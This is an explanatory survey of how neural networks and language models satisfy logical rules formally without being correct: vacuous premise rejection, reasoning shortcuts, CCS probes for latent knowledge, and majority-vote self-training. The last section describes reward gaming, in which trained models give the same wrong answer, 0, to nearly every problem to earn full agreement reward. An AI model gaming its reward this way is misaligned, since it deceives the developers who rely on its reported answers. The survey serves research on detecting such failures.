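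The imbalance also grows during training. If gradient descent moves only these two scores, in small steps, p has fallen to 1% by the time q has risen to about 7%. The rule then holds with 99% probability, and hardly any loss remains to raise q further. The DL2 loss for "p is 0 or q is 1" is p(1 − q), and its gradient is split between p and q in the same eight-to-one ratio.

The other fuzzy translation, b/a, gives a loss here of log p − log q, which pushes the premise down by 0.40 and the conclusion up by 0.95. A developer could apparently avoid the problem by choosing this formula instead.

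In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) trained a network on MNIST with labels for 1% of the images. They applied rules to the rest, such as "if x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y show the same digit". They measured how much of the gradient went to the rules' conclusions and, using the labels withheld from training, how much of it pushed in the right direction.

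| Translation of "if A then B" | Gradient going to the conclusion | Correct share, conclusion | Correct share, premise | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | – | – | – | 95.0% |
| 1 − a + ab | 8% | 85% | 99% | 96.9% |
| b/a, at most 1 | 86% | 1% | 97% | 94.0% |
| 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 100% | 7% | – | 90.6% |

The formula that mostly lowers premises did best, and almost all of its adjustments to premises were correct. The two that concentrate on conclusions made the network perform worse than it did with no rules. This is because most pairs of images are not two zeros, so when the rule is violated, the premise is usually wrong. Van Krieken and colleagues compare this to the rule that all ravens are black. If a network labels something as a raven that isn't black, it has more likely misclassified another object than got a raven's colour wrong.

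Lowering the premise is therefore reasonable when premises are rarely true, and it often corrects the error. It fails when the premise is true and the network does not predict the conclusion. Those are the cases that matter if the developer added the rule to teach the network the conclusion.

A model can't satisfy many of the rules discussed so far by making their premise false, because the premise concerns only the inputs. In the negation rule, the tester makes the premise true by writing the questions, and training the model can't change that. A model can satisfy a rule vacuously only when the premise depends on the model's own predictions, as in "if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z" from the work on sentence pairs.

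### A digit classifier with no labels for 6

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration of vacuous satisfaction in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, first presented at a 2023 conference. They removed the labels from all the sixes in the MNIST training set and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned by 180 degrees is a 9, then the original image is a 6. The network was trained on labelled nines, so in principle it could use the rule to learn the sixes.

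They then measured three rates on images of 6: how often the network obeyed the rule, how often it did so by rejecting the premise ("the rotated image is not a 9"), and how often it reached the conclusion ("this is a 6"). Trained on the remaining labels alone, the network obeyed the rule on 27.4% of these images, always by rejecting the premise. Adding the semantic loss raised that rate to 97.0%, and DL2 raised it to 91.3%, but with either one the network still reached the conclusion on 0.0% of the images. With Li, Liu and colleagues' own method, which uses what they call dual variables, the network obeyed the rule on 98.9% of the images and reached the conclusion on 97.7%.

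These rates determine the results a tester would get by using the rule as an alarm. The figures below are per thousand images of 6.

| Training | Not recognised as 6 | Alarms | Missed 6, no alarm | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1,000 | 726 | 274 | 72.6% |
| With DL2 | 1,000 | 87 | 913 | 8.7% |
| With semantic loss | 1,000 | 30 | 970 | 3.0% |
| With dual variables | 23 | 11 | 12 | 48% |

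Before training on the rule, the alarm worked well. It went off for 72.6% of the sixes, and the network was wrong about all of them. Training with the semantic loss removed 696 of the 726 alarms without correcting any errors, so the compliance was purely formal. The violation rate fell to 3.0%, which a developer without labels for the sixes would have taken for success.

The semantic loss also reduced accuracy over all ten digits, from 89.4% to 85.5% on MNIST and from 75.4% to 48.7% on USPS, a second collection of digits. This is probably because a rotated 6 looks like a 9, so a network that learns not to classify rotated sixes as nines may also start rejecting real nines. DL2 reduced accuracy less, by 0.1 points on MNIST and 5.5 on USPS.

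The counts depend on a tolerance. Li, Liu and colleagues treated a condition as met only when the relevant value came within 0.01 of its target, so a network that chose "6" with 95% confidence would not count as having recognised the image. This hardly affects the first three rows, where the overall accuracy also fits a network that misreads every 6. In the last row, however, some of the 23 "unrecognised" sixes may have had the right label at lower confidence, and some of the 11 alarms may have been false. The 48% is therefore the share of images without a confident "6" that set off the alarm.

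As in the earlier example of 1,000 answers, repair has lowered the detection rate. The alarm now misses about half of the failures, up from 27%, but very few failures are left. Among images of 6 that pass, the error rate has dropped from 100% to about 1.2%.

### The dual-variable remedy

DL2 multiplies the costs of the two ways to satisfy "not P, or Q". Li, Liu and colleagues use a weighted average instead:

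cost = τ × (cost of "not P") + (1 − τ) × (cost of Q).

The weight τ lies between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it together with the network to reduce the loss. It is meant to record how each input should satisfy the rule. For an image of a 6, τ should approach 0, so that only the conclusion counts and the network gains nothing by rejecting the premise. For rules joined by "and", training instead adjusts the weights to increase the loss, shifting them towards whichever part has the highest loss. The method also adjusts the overall strength of the rule during training, so the developer doesn't have to choose a fixed penalty weight.

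The formula alone does not rule out the shortcut. If the loss is p for "not P" and 1 − q for Q, and τ starts at one half, the earlier numbers give a push of 0.12 on the premise and 0.024 on the conclusion, still a ratio of five to one. τ also moves towards rejecting the premise, because that has a loss of 0.6, while accepting the conclusion has a loss of 0.95. It moves the other way only if p + q exceeds one. The labelled nines can bring this about. If they hold p, the network's probability for "the rotated image is a 9", at 0.99, accepting the conclusion has the lower loss as soon as q exceeds 1%.

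Li, Liu and colleagues report that the weights did converge to the intended side for the sixes. But the method seems to depend on how training goes, and a later attempt to reproduce the result failed. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, repeated the task with 10,000 training examples and found:

| Method | Accuracy, all digits | Premise rejected, images of 6 | Recognised as 6 |
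|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Li, Liu and colleagues' method | 83.5% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 87.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

Takemura and Inoue trained for 5 passes through the data, while Li, Liu and colleagues trained for 60, so the remedy may have needed more training. Either way, a developer cannot assume the remedy has worked.

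Two other methods did learn the 6. One, DeepStochLog, combines a network with a probabilistic grammar. The other, Takemura and Inoue's own method, encodes the rules as a matrix, with an extra variable that becomes true when the outputs break a rule. Training pushes this variable towards zero. They credit their method's success to the direct link between each output of the network and one statement in the logic. They acknowledge that this cannot be the whole explanation, because NeurASP has the same kind of link and recognised no sixes, while DeepStochLog succeeded by other means. When they hid the nines instead of the sixes, their method recognised only 65.6% of the nines and DeepStochLog 96.2%. Nobody yet seems to have a reliable way to predict which method will avoid the shortcut on a new task.

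### Higher satisfaction with larger errors

A rule with no premise to falsify can also go wrong. In another experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the shortest distance between any two of 15 linked points, where each link had a length from 1 to 9. True shortest distances obey two rules. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and going from A to B through C is never shorter than the shortest route from A to B.

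DL2 raised the satisfaction rate from 43.9% to 65.3%, with a tolerance of one unit of distance, but the mean absolute error also rose by about 30%, from 2.07 to 2.68. The dual-variable method reached a satisfaction rate of 69.0% and lowered the error to 1.87.

Such rules permit large errors. A network that predicted a distance of 10 between every two points would satisfy both rules, since 10 equals 10 and is less than 10 + 10. The DL2 network does not seem to have done anything so crude. Li, Liu and colleagues found that the networks trained with existing methods fitted the training examples almost perfectly but did badly on new ones.

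Their other experiments with DL2 show that the satisfaction rate is a poor indicator of accuracy. One task was to read handwritten formulas and calculate the result, with the rule that two operators such as + and × never appear next to each other. Another was to sort photographs into 100 classes, with the rule that the total probability of a group of classes, such as "people", must be close to either 0% or 100%.

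| Task | Satisfaction without → with DL2 | Accuracy without → with DL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas, 5% of data labelled | 81.5% → 86.6% | 75.6% → 79.3% |
| Formulas, 2% of data labelled | 64.0% → 57.5% | 57.4% → 62.9% |
| Photographs, DenseNet100 network | 39.7% → 62.2% | 36.2% → 40.8% |
| Photographs, ResNet50 network | 48.5% → 78.4% | 46.6% → 45.3% |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 63.0% → 31.2% | 51.0% → 32.6% |

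The change in satisfaction rate alone would have correctly predicted whether accuracy rose or fell in three of the five cases. Both rose in two cases and both fell in one. In the other two they moved in opposite directions, though ResNet50's loss of accuracy is within the variation between runs. The VGG16 results also varied a lot between runs.

These results come from small networks on old benchmarks, and Li, Liu and colleagues were comparing DL2 with their own method, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other systems. But the table does show that a rise in satisfaction is, by itself, weak evidence of repair.

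### Violations where the premise holds

For rules with a premise, Li, Gupta and colleagues distinguish two violation rates. The global rate is the share of all cases that break the rule. The conditional rate is the share that break it among only those cases where the model's own predictions make the premise true. They introduced the conditional rate because a model can lower the global rate just by making fewer predictions that satisfy the premise.

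The two rates can move in opposite directions even when nobody trains on the rule. Li, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on 5% of their labelled sentence pairs, then fine-tuned it again on the same kind of data. The global violation rate for the symmetry rule ("if one sentence contradicts the other, the reverse also holds") fell from 25.3% to 22.1%, while the conditional rate rose from 62.4% to 67.1%. Dividing the global rate by the conditional rate gives the share of pairs for which the model predicted a contradiction in at least one order, which fell from about 41% to 33%. The model broke the rule less often because it predicted fewer contradictions, even though the ones it did predict were less consistent. When Li, Gupta and colleagues later trained on the rules, both rates fell.

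The conditional rate shows the problem with the missing sixes. Without the rule, the premise held on 726 of every thousand images of 6, and the network broke the rule on all 726, a conditional rate of 100%. After training with the semantic loss, the premise held on 30 per thousand, and the network broke the rule on all 30. The global rate had fallen by 96%, but the conditional rate was still 100%. With dual variables, the premise held on 503 per thousand, and the network broke the rule on 11 of them, or 2.2%.

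A tester can compute the conditional rate without knowing any correct answers, but she needs to report it with the number of cases where the premise holds. In Takemura and Inoue's experiment, the model trained with the semantic loss rejected the premise 100.0% of the time, which leaves few or no cases from which to calculate a rate. The sentence-pair model that answers "Neutral" to everything has no conditional violations because its answers never make a premise true. A sharp fall in the number of cases where the premise holds is a warning sign. If the tester knows from how she built the test that the premise should be true, as with images of rotated sixes, she can count every rejection of it as an error.

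The diagnostic also detects only one of the two ways a network can cheat on "if P then Q". Suppose a network mistook upside-down fours for nines. It could satisfy the rule by classifying the fours as sixes. Its conditional rate on those images would then be zero, even though both answers were wrong. A tester who looked only at images of 6 would miss the errors. The diagnostic also doesn't detect reasoning shortcuts, where the premise and conclusion both come out true but the network's internal concepts don't mean what the rule's writers intended.

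## Rules satisfied by the wrong concepts

Many systems that combine neural networks with logic work in two steps. A network turns an image into concepts, such as "this digit is a 3", and a rule turns the concepts into a final answer, or label, such as the sum of two digits. Developers usually have the labels to train on but not the correct concepts, which are expensive to annotate. If several ways of reading the images lead to the right labels, the training loss is the same for all of them.

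A network that learns one of the unintended readings has taken a reasoning shortcut. Unlike vacuous satisfaction, this doesn't require the network to predict that a rule's premise is false.

### Two inverted bits

The smallest example uses exclusive or (XOR). Each input shows two bits, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

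| True bits | Bits as read | Correct label | Label from the bits as read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network satisfies the rule 100% of the time but gets the value of every bit wrong, so checking the rule detects none of the errors.

The same rule works well on a network that makes random mistakes. If a network misreads each bit independently 10% of the time, it gets at least one bit wrong on 19% of inputs. The label is wrong when the network misreads exactly one bit, which happens on 18% of inputs, so the rule catches about 95% of faulty readings. Training on the rule penalises these one-bit errors. A network that already reads 90% of bits correctly will probably move to the correct reading, but one that starts out unable to tell the bits apart could just as easily end up with the inverted reading.

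Longer inputs allow many more wrong readings. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, counted them for three bits, where the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Each label follows from four combinations of bits, and a network can read any of these as any other without changing the label. This gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings, only one of which is correct. If the network must keep enough information to reconstruct its input, it can't read two different inputs the same way, but 4! × 4! = 576 readings remain. They show that when a network can learn any reading, labels alone identify the correct one only if each label follows from a single combination of concepts.

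### Shortcuts as optimal solutions

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible but uses the wrong concepts. A better optimiser therefore can't remove it. They say the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture.

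The count of 65,536 assumes a network that reads all three bits together. If the same small network reads the bits separately, it can only copy, invert or ignore each one. Inverting all three bits turns an odd number of ones into an even number, so only copying gives the right labels. Marconato and colleagues trained models on the three-bit task with three different methods until they had 30 near-optimal models per method. All of them had taken shortcuts when the network read the bits together, and none had when it read them separately. Reading the bits separately would not prevent shortcuts with two bits, because inverting both leaves the label unchanged.

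Networks can also satisfy a rule with the wrong concepts when the training data are incomplete. In another experiment, networks read pairs of handwritten digits and learned only from their sums. The training set contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and none of them mixed an even digit with an odd one. A network could therefore read even digits as odd ones, and odd as even, and still get every training sum right.

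Another task used real driving scenes. The network had to recognise 21 concepts, such as an obstacle or a clear road, and rules used these concepts to derive four possible actions, such as stopping or turning left. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.

| Task | Method | F1, labels | F1, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1% | 0.1% |
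| Digit sums | Semantic loss | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Digit sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1% | 0.3% |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Driving | DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |

The network trained with the semantic loss got nearly every sum right but misread nearly every digit. DeepProbLog uses probabilistic logic to derive its labels from the concepts, so its predictions obey the rules by construction. A developer who monitored only the violation rate would see no difference between the last two rows.

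Shortcuts can become dangerous when developers reuse the learned concepts in a new task. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. A network can always choose the right action while classifying pedestrians as red lights. If developers then install it in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may not stop for pedestrians. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, warns that people are likely to take the names of learned concepts at face value.

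Adding a second task can prevent this if the shortcut then raises the training loss. In another experiment, all three methods had concept scores of 0.0% when networks learned only from the sums of digit pairs, and 38% to 78% when they learned only from the products. When the same networks had to get both the sum and the product right, the scores rose to between 98% and 100%. This fits the arithmetic, because the sum and product of two numbers determine them up to order.

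Labelled concepts can also help, but how much depends on the method. In the experiment with 16 pairs, adding some concept labels left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1%. The score reached 88.0% only when Marconato and colleagues also penalised the network for using too few of the available concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used an architecture based on prototypes of each concept and raised DeepProbLog's score on this kind of task from 4% to 96% with only one labelled example per concept.

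### Checking whether the rules allow only one reading

Developers can look for shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the search as a constraint satisfaction problem. A solver looks for every way of assigning concepts to the network's outputs that satisfies all the rules. If the intended assignment is the only one, the learning task has no shortcuts.

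In their first example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. One rule requires the first and last to add up to 3, and another requires the same of the middle two. Even if each digit may be used only once, eight assignments satisfy both rules, including one that swaps 1 and 2.

Takemura and colleagues call a set of rules discriminative if swapping two concepts in a valid assignment always breaks a rule. They prove that every shortcut-free problem with one concept per output has this property, but the property does not guarantee that a problem is shortcut-free. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each output to be one more than the previous one, counting 0 as the number after 2. These rules are discriminative because swapping any two digits in a valid assignment breaks a rule. However, (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which shift every digit,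 satisfy the rules as well as the intended assignment (0, 1, 2) does.

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a problem is shortcut-free is coNP-complete, so no efficient method works for every problem unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A single alternative assignment, which can be checked quickly, is enough to show that a problem has shortcuts, but showing that it has none may require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Their solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks, though it stopped counting at 10,000 assignments.

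When the solver finds a shortcut, their greedy repair algorithm picks an output that the shortcut gets wrong and adds a rule fixing that output to its correct concept. It repeats the search and repair until no shortcuts are left. The table shows results for five of the tasks.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each concept is used once | Rules added by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
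| Digit sums, digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Digit sums, even or odd pairs | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Patterns of shapes (Kandinsky) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |

The first task is the XOR example again. It has one shortcut, which one added rule removes. In the last two tasks, repair added as many rules as there were outputs. Each added rule states what one output means, so the repair amounted to giving the correct concept for every output, and the original rules saved no work. However, the algorithm does not always find the smallest repair. Takemura and colleagues also took the rules for these two tasks from a few made-up examples, and a full training set could leave fewer shortcuts.

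Greedy repair failed on two other tasks. One was a second driving task with 21 outputs, where it had not finished after 100 rounds. This is puzzling because each round should fix an output that was still open, so 21 rounds should have been enough.

A shortcut-free set of rules is useful for testing because training cannot weaken it. Only the intended assignment satisfies the rules, so a network that consistently swaps or merges concepts must break at least one of them, however long it has been trained to comply. Passing the whole set on inputs that cover every rule therefore rules out this kind of error. The network may still make occasional mistakes that cancel out. For example, a network that usually reads digits correctly may misread a 2 as a 3 and a 3 as a 2 in the same sum, which leaves the total at 5.

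### The same accuracy with and without an alarm

Even when only one reading satisfies the rules, training may not find it. Takemura and Inoue trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, using four sums as rules: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These determine 0 and 1, but a network can satisfy all four while reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Takemura and Inoue then added up to three more sums and measured how many digits the networks read correctly.

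| Sums in training | Matrix method | NeurASP, digit pairs listed | NeurASP, arithmetic | Semantic loss | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41.1% | 41.1% | 41.0% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| Also 0 + 2 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 41.1% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| Also 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1% | 91.7% | 91.5% | 19.4% | 0.2% |
| Also 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 81.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 23.2% | 0.2% |
| Also 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 27.1% | 0.2% |

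About 41% of MNIST's test images of these five digits show a 0 or a 1. A network that reads 0 and 1 correctly and the other three digits wrong, as the shortcut allows, would therefore score about 41%, which matches the scores in the first row.

Adding a fifth sum, 0 + 2 = 2, removes every shortcut because it fixes the meaning of 2, after which 2 + 3 = 5 fixes 3 and 2 + 4 = 6 fixes 4. The arithmetic version of NeurASP still scored 41.1%, the same as with four sums, but its errors now had to violate at least one rule. A check for violations could have found none with four sums but would have detected the errors with five.

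The low scores on the right of the table, 19.1% and 0.2%, suggest that training failed to satisfy the rules, which a check could have detected. Any reading that satisfies the four original sums gets 0 and 1 right, which gives about 41%. Takemura and Inoue instead describe networks trained with the semantic loss as satisfying the constraints with incorrect concepts.

The comparison between methods is also less clear than it looks, because listing digit pairs may have given the network more information about the concepts than the sum alone does. In the listed version of NeurASP, the example rule for a sum of 5 specifies the digits 2 and 3, although 1 and 4 also add up to 5.

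In another experiment, the label was the remainder after dividing the sum of two digits by a number *k*. With *k* = 2, the label shows only whether the sum is odd or even. All the methods struggled to learn the digits for *k* from 2 to 5, where many pairs share each label.

### Searching for truth with the negation rule

The same problem arises when researchers use logical rules to look for knowledge inside a language model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The training uses no labels for which statements are true, and it leaves the model unchanged.

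CCS starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". It gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations. It then subtracts the average activation for each answer, so that the probe cannot simply learn which word came last. The probe turns each set of activations into a probability, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises

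L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the negation rule. Answering 50% to everything satisfies this rule, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer, were correct 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put false answers in the prompt to mislead UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed high at 83.8%.

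However, the loss cannot distinguish truth from falsehood, because probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01 in either order. This is the inverted reading from the XOR example. Burns and colleagues dealt with it by using the known answers to choose the more accurate direction.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains a certain word. The probe outputs p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h*. These probabilities sum to one and one of them is zero, so both terms of the loss vanish. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) likewise notes that we would expect this kind of consistency from any two-valued variable.

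The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple linear probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to questions about whether film reviews were positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, chance level, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted what Alice thought of the film.

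They also found that CCS gave similar answers to principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most and does not use the negation rule. So the rule may have contributed little to the original results. The probes seem to have found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations, which was only sometimes truth.

### Rules that distinguish truth from its opposite

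Adding a rule for "and" can remove some of the ambiguity, as Burns and colleagues suggest. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false. Whichever side the probe puts this combined claim on is the false side. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this idea in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to run CCS without any labels. It works because swapping true and false changes the rule for "and" but not the rule for negation.

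But the extra rule does not distinguish the model's knowledge from Alice's opinions, because Alice's beliefs also obey the rule for "and" if they are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect richer sets of rules to exclude features like "Banana", but not the beliefs of people whom a model has learned to simulate. In a post on the Alignment Forum, they gave a probability of more than 95% that CCS would not directly help to implement alignment strategies, and about 70% that the same is true of consistency-based methods without labels in general.

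Another approach is to remove the distracting features. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, cluster the activations and adjust each cluster separately before training the probe. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried this on a limited scale and still concluded that no existing method is reliable.

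Canavan and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama 3.1, an open model, with more realistic distractions. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods instead sorted the statements mainly by political leaning.

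They also tried to fix the meaning of "true" with labels from an easier task, judging statements that one number is larger than another. They trained a probe only on these labels and tested it on separating safe computer commands from malicious ones. It ranked a safe example above a malicious one 87% of the time on the larger Llama model and 67% on the smaller one, where chance is 50%. Combining the easy labels with the CCS loss helped in some tests but not reliably. With digits, one labelled image per concept could be enough because the label applied to the concept the network had to learn. A label for "7 is larger than 5" helps with malicious commands only if the model represents truth in the same way in both tasks, and checking this requires labels for the harder task.

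## Training on agreement: answers that are consistent and wrong

If a model gives two different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. Testers apply this rule by asking a model the same question many times and counting how often the final answers match. In models that haven't been trained for consistency, answers that match more often are also more often correct, but testers can't detect an error this way if the model makes it every time.

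Developers have also used agreement as a reward, which lets them train on questions that have no answer key. The results range from large gains in accuracy to models that give the same wrong answer to everything.

### The majority-vote reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model on maths problems this way. At each step, the model solves 16 problems 32 times each. A program extracts the final answers and treats the most common answer to each problem as correct. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training then makes solutions more likely if they scored above the average for their problem and less likely if they scored below it. The updated model then generates the answers that determine the majority at the next step. This is ordinary RLVR except for the source of the "correct" answer.

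Suppose a model answers a question with 12 half of the time, 15 in 30% of cases and 20 in the remaining 20%, and the correct answer is 15. With enough samples, 12 wins the vote. The average reward is 0.5, so solutions ending in 12 score 0.5 above average and all others score 0.5 below, including the correct ones. In a simple model of training, each answer has its own logit, and a step of size 1 changes it by the answer's probability times this difference:

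- for 12: 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25
- for 15: 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.15
- for 20: 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.10

Repeating the calculation gives these probabilities:

| | Start | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 50% | 59% | 92% |
| 15 (correct) | 30% | 24% | 4% |
| 20 (wrong) | 20% | 17% | 4% |
| Chance that two samples agree | 38% | 44% | 85% |

Agreement more than doubles while accuracy falls from 30% to 4%. If 12 had been the correct answer, the same ten steps would have raised accuracy from 50% to 92%. The training therefore produces repair on a question when the model's most common answer was already correct, and formal compliance otherwise.

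*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) extend this to other rewards derived from a model's own outputs, such as rewards for confidence. They find that all of these rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences.

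If training on one question did not change the answers to others, the accuracy of the original model's majority vote would be a ceiling. Once the model always gave the answer to each question that was most common at the start, a single answer would be right exactly as often as that vote.

### Improvement followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. With each set, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. Training on two of the sets worked about as well as training with the correct answers.

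The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems, mostly from competition mathematics. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did for a model trained with the correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while that model kept improving. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs after the collapse, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

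This earns the highest possible reward, because the reward only compares solutions to the same problem with one another. In the simple model above, the most likely answer to each question stays the same, so training would not produce a single answer to every question. But a real network uses the same parameters for all questions, and always giving the same answer can be easier to learn than solving the problems.

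In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Its accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. The paper includes two examples from the collapsed model. At step 846, the researchers asked it how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a mole fraction of 0.0348. It correctly calculated 68.4 g in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. Another question was about a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a friction of kω, where ω is the speed. The model's reasoning contained the correct maximum speed, τ₀/k, but its final answer was again 0. All the sampled solutions ended in 0, so they all earned full reward.

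On these two questions, checking for agreement detected no errors, because the final answers were all wrong but consistent with each other. Comparing each final answer with the reasoning before it would have caught both errors.

Only one of the models that Rahman and colleagues trained, a model specialised in mathematics, held up under majority-vote rewards. Rewarding models for their own confidence led to collapse in every setting. A small Llama model that had gained nothing from majority voting did improve after they gave it more mathematical text and then examples of written-out reasoning. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that when a model collapses depends more on the original model than on the details of the method. They use the number of steps before collapse as a quick measure of how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning.

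Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They held out 1% of DAPO with its correct answers and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. This worked well, but it requires some known answers.
- **Fixing the votes in advance.** The original model votes once on every problem, and those answers serve as labels throughout. Training was much more stable and about as effective. A model that answers 0 to everything no longer earns a reward unless the original vote was 0. However, wrong votes also stay in place.
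- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse considerably, even when they used the size of the majority to judge which problems were easy.

Collapse also did not occur when they trained on only 30 competition problems. Nearly every problem soon had its own unanimous answer, so all its solutions earned the same reward and there was nothing left to reinforce. He and colleagues also found that small sets of problems prevent collapse, even when the most common answer to every problem is initially wrong. But when every answer is unanimous, a tester can no longer use agreement to tell which problems the model got right.

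### Why wrong votes often cancel out

Training on votes can also raise accuracy above the ceiling that the simple model predicts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this training raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Even single answers from the trained model were more accurate than the original vote, so the model must have learned something from one problem that helped with another.

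Their explanation is that each training step adds up the changes suggested by hundreds of problems and applies the sum to shared parameters. A problem's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the answers to that problem. Wrong votes do little harm if they push the parameters in unrelated directions, because 256 unrelated pushes of equal size add up to only about 16 times a single push (the square root of 256), while 256 pushes in the same direction would add up to 256 times a single push. Correct votes share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh even many wrong ones.

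Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Using the same solutions, they compared the update that majority votes would produce with the one correct answers would produce. The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After correcting for sampling noise, they found a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, for every model. On one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, they also corrupted correct rewards, either at random or by a rule based on the length of the solution.

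| Reward | Solutions with the wrong reward | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Errors that depend on length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

(The correction can push an estimate slightly above 1.) At the same 20.4% error rate, random errors left the direction of training intact, but systematic errors nearly destroyed it.

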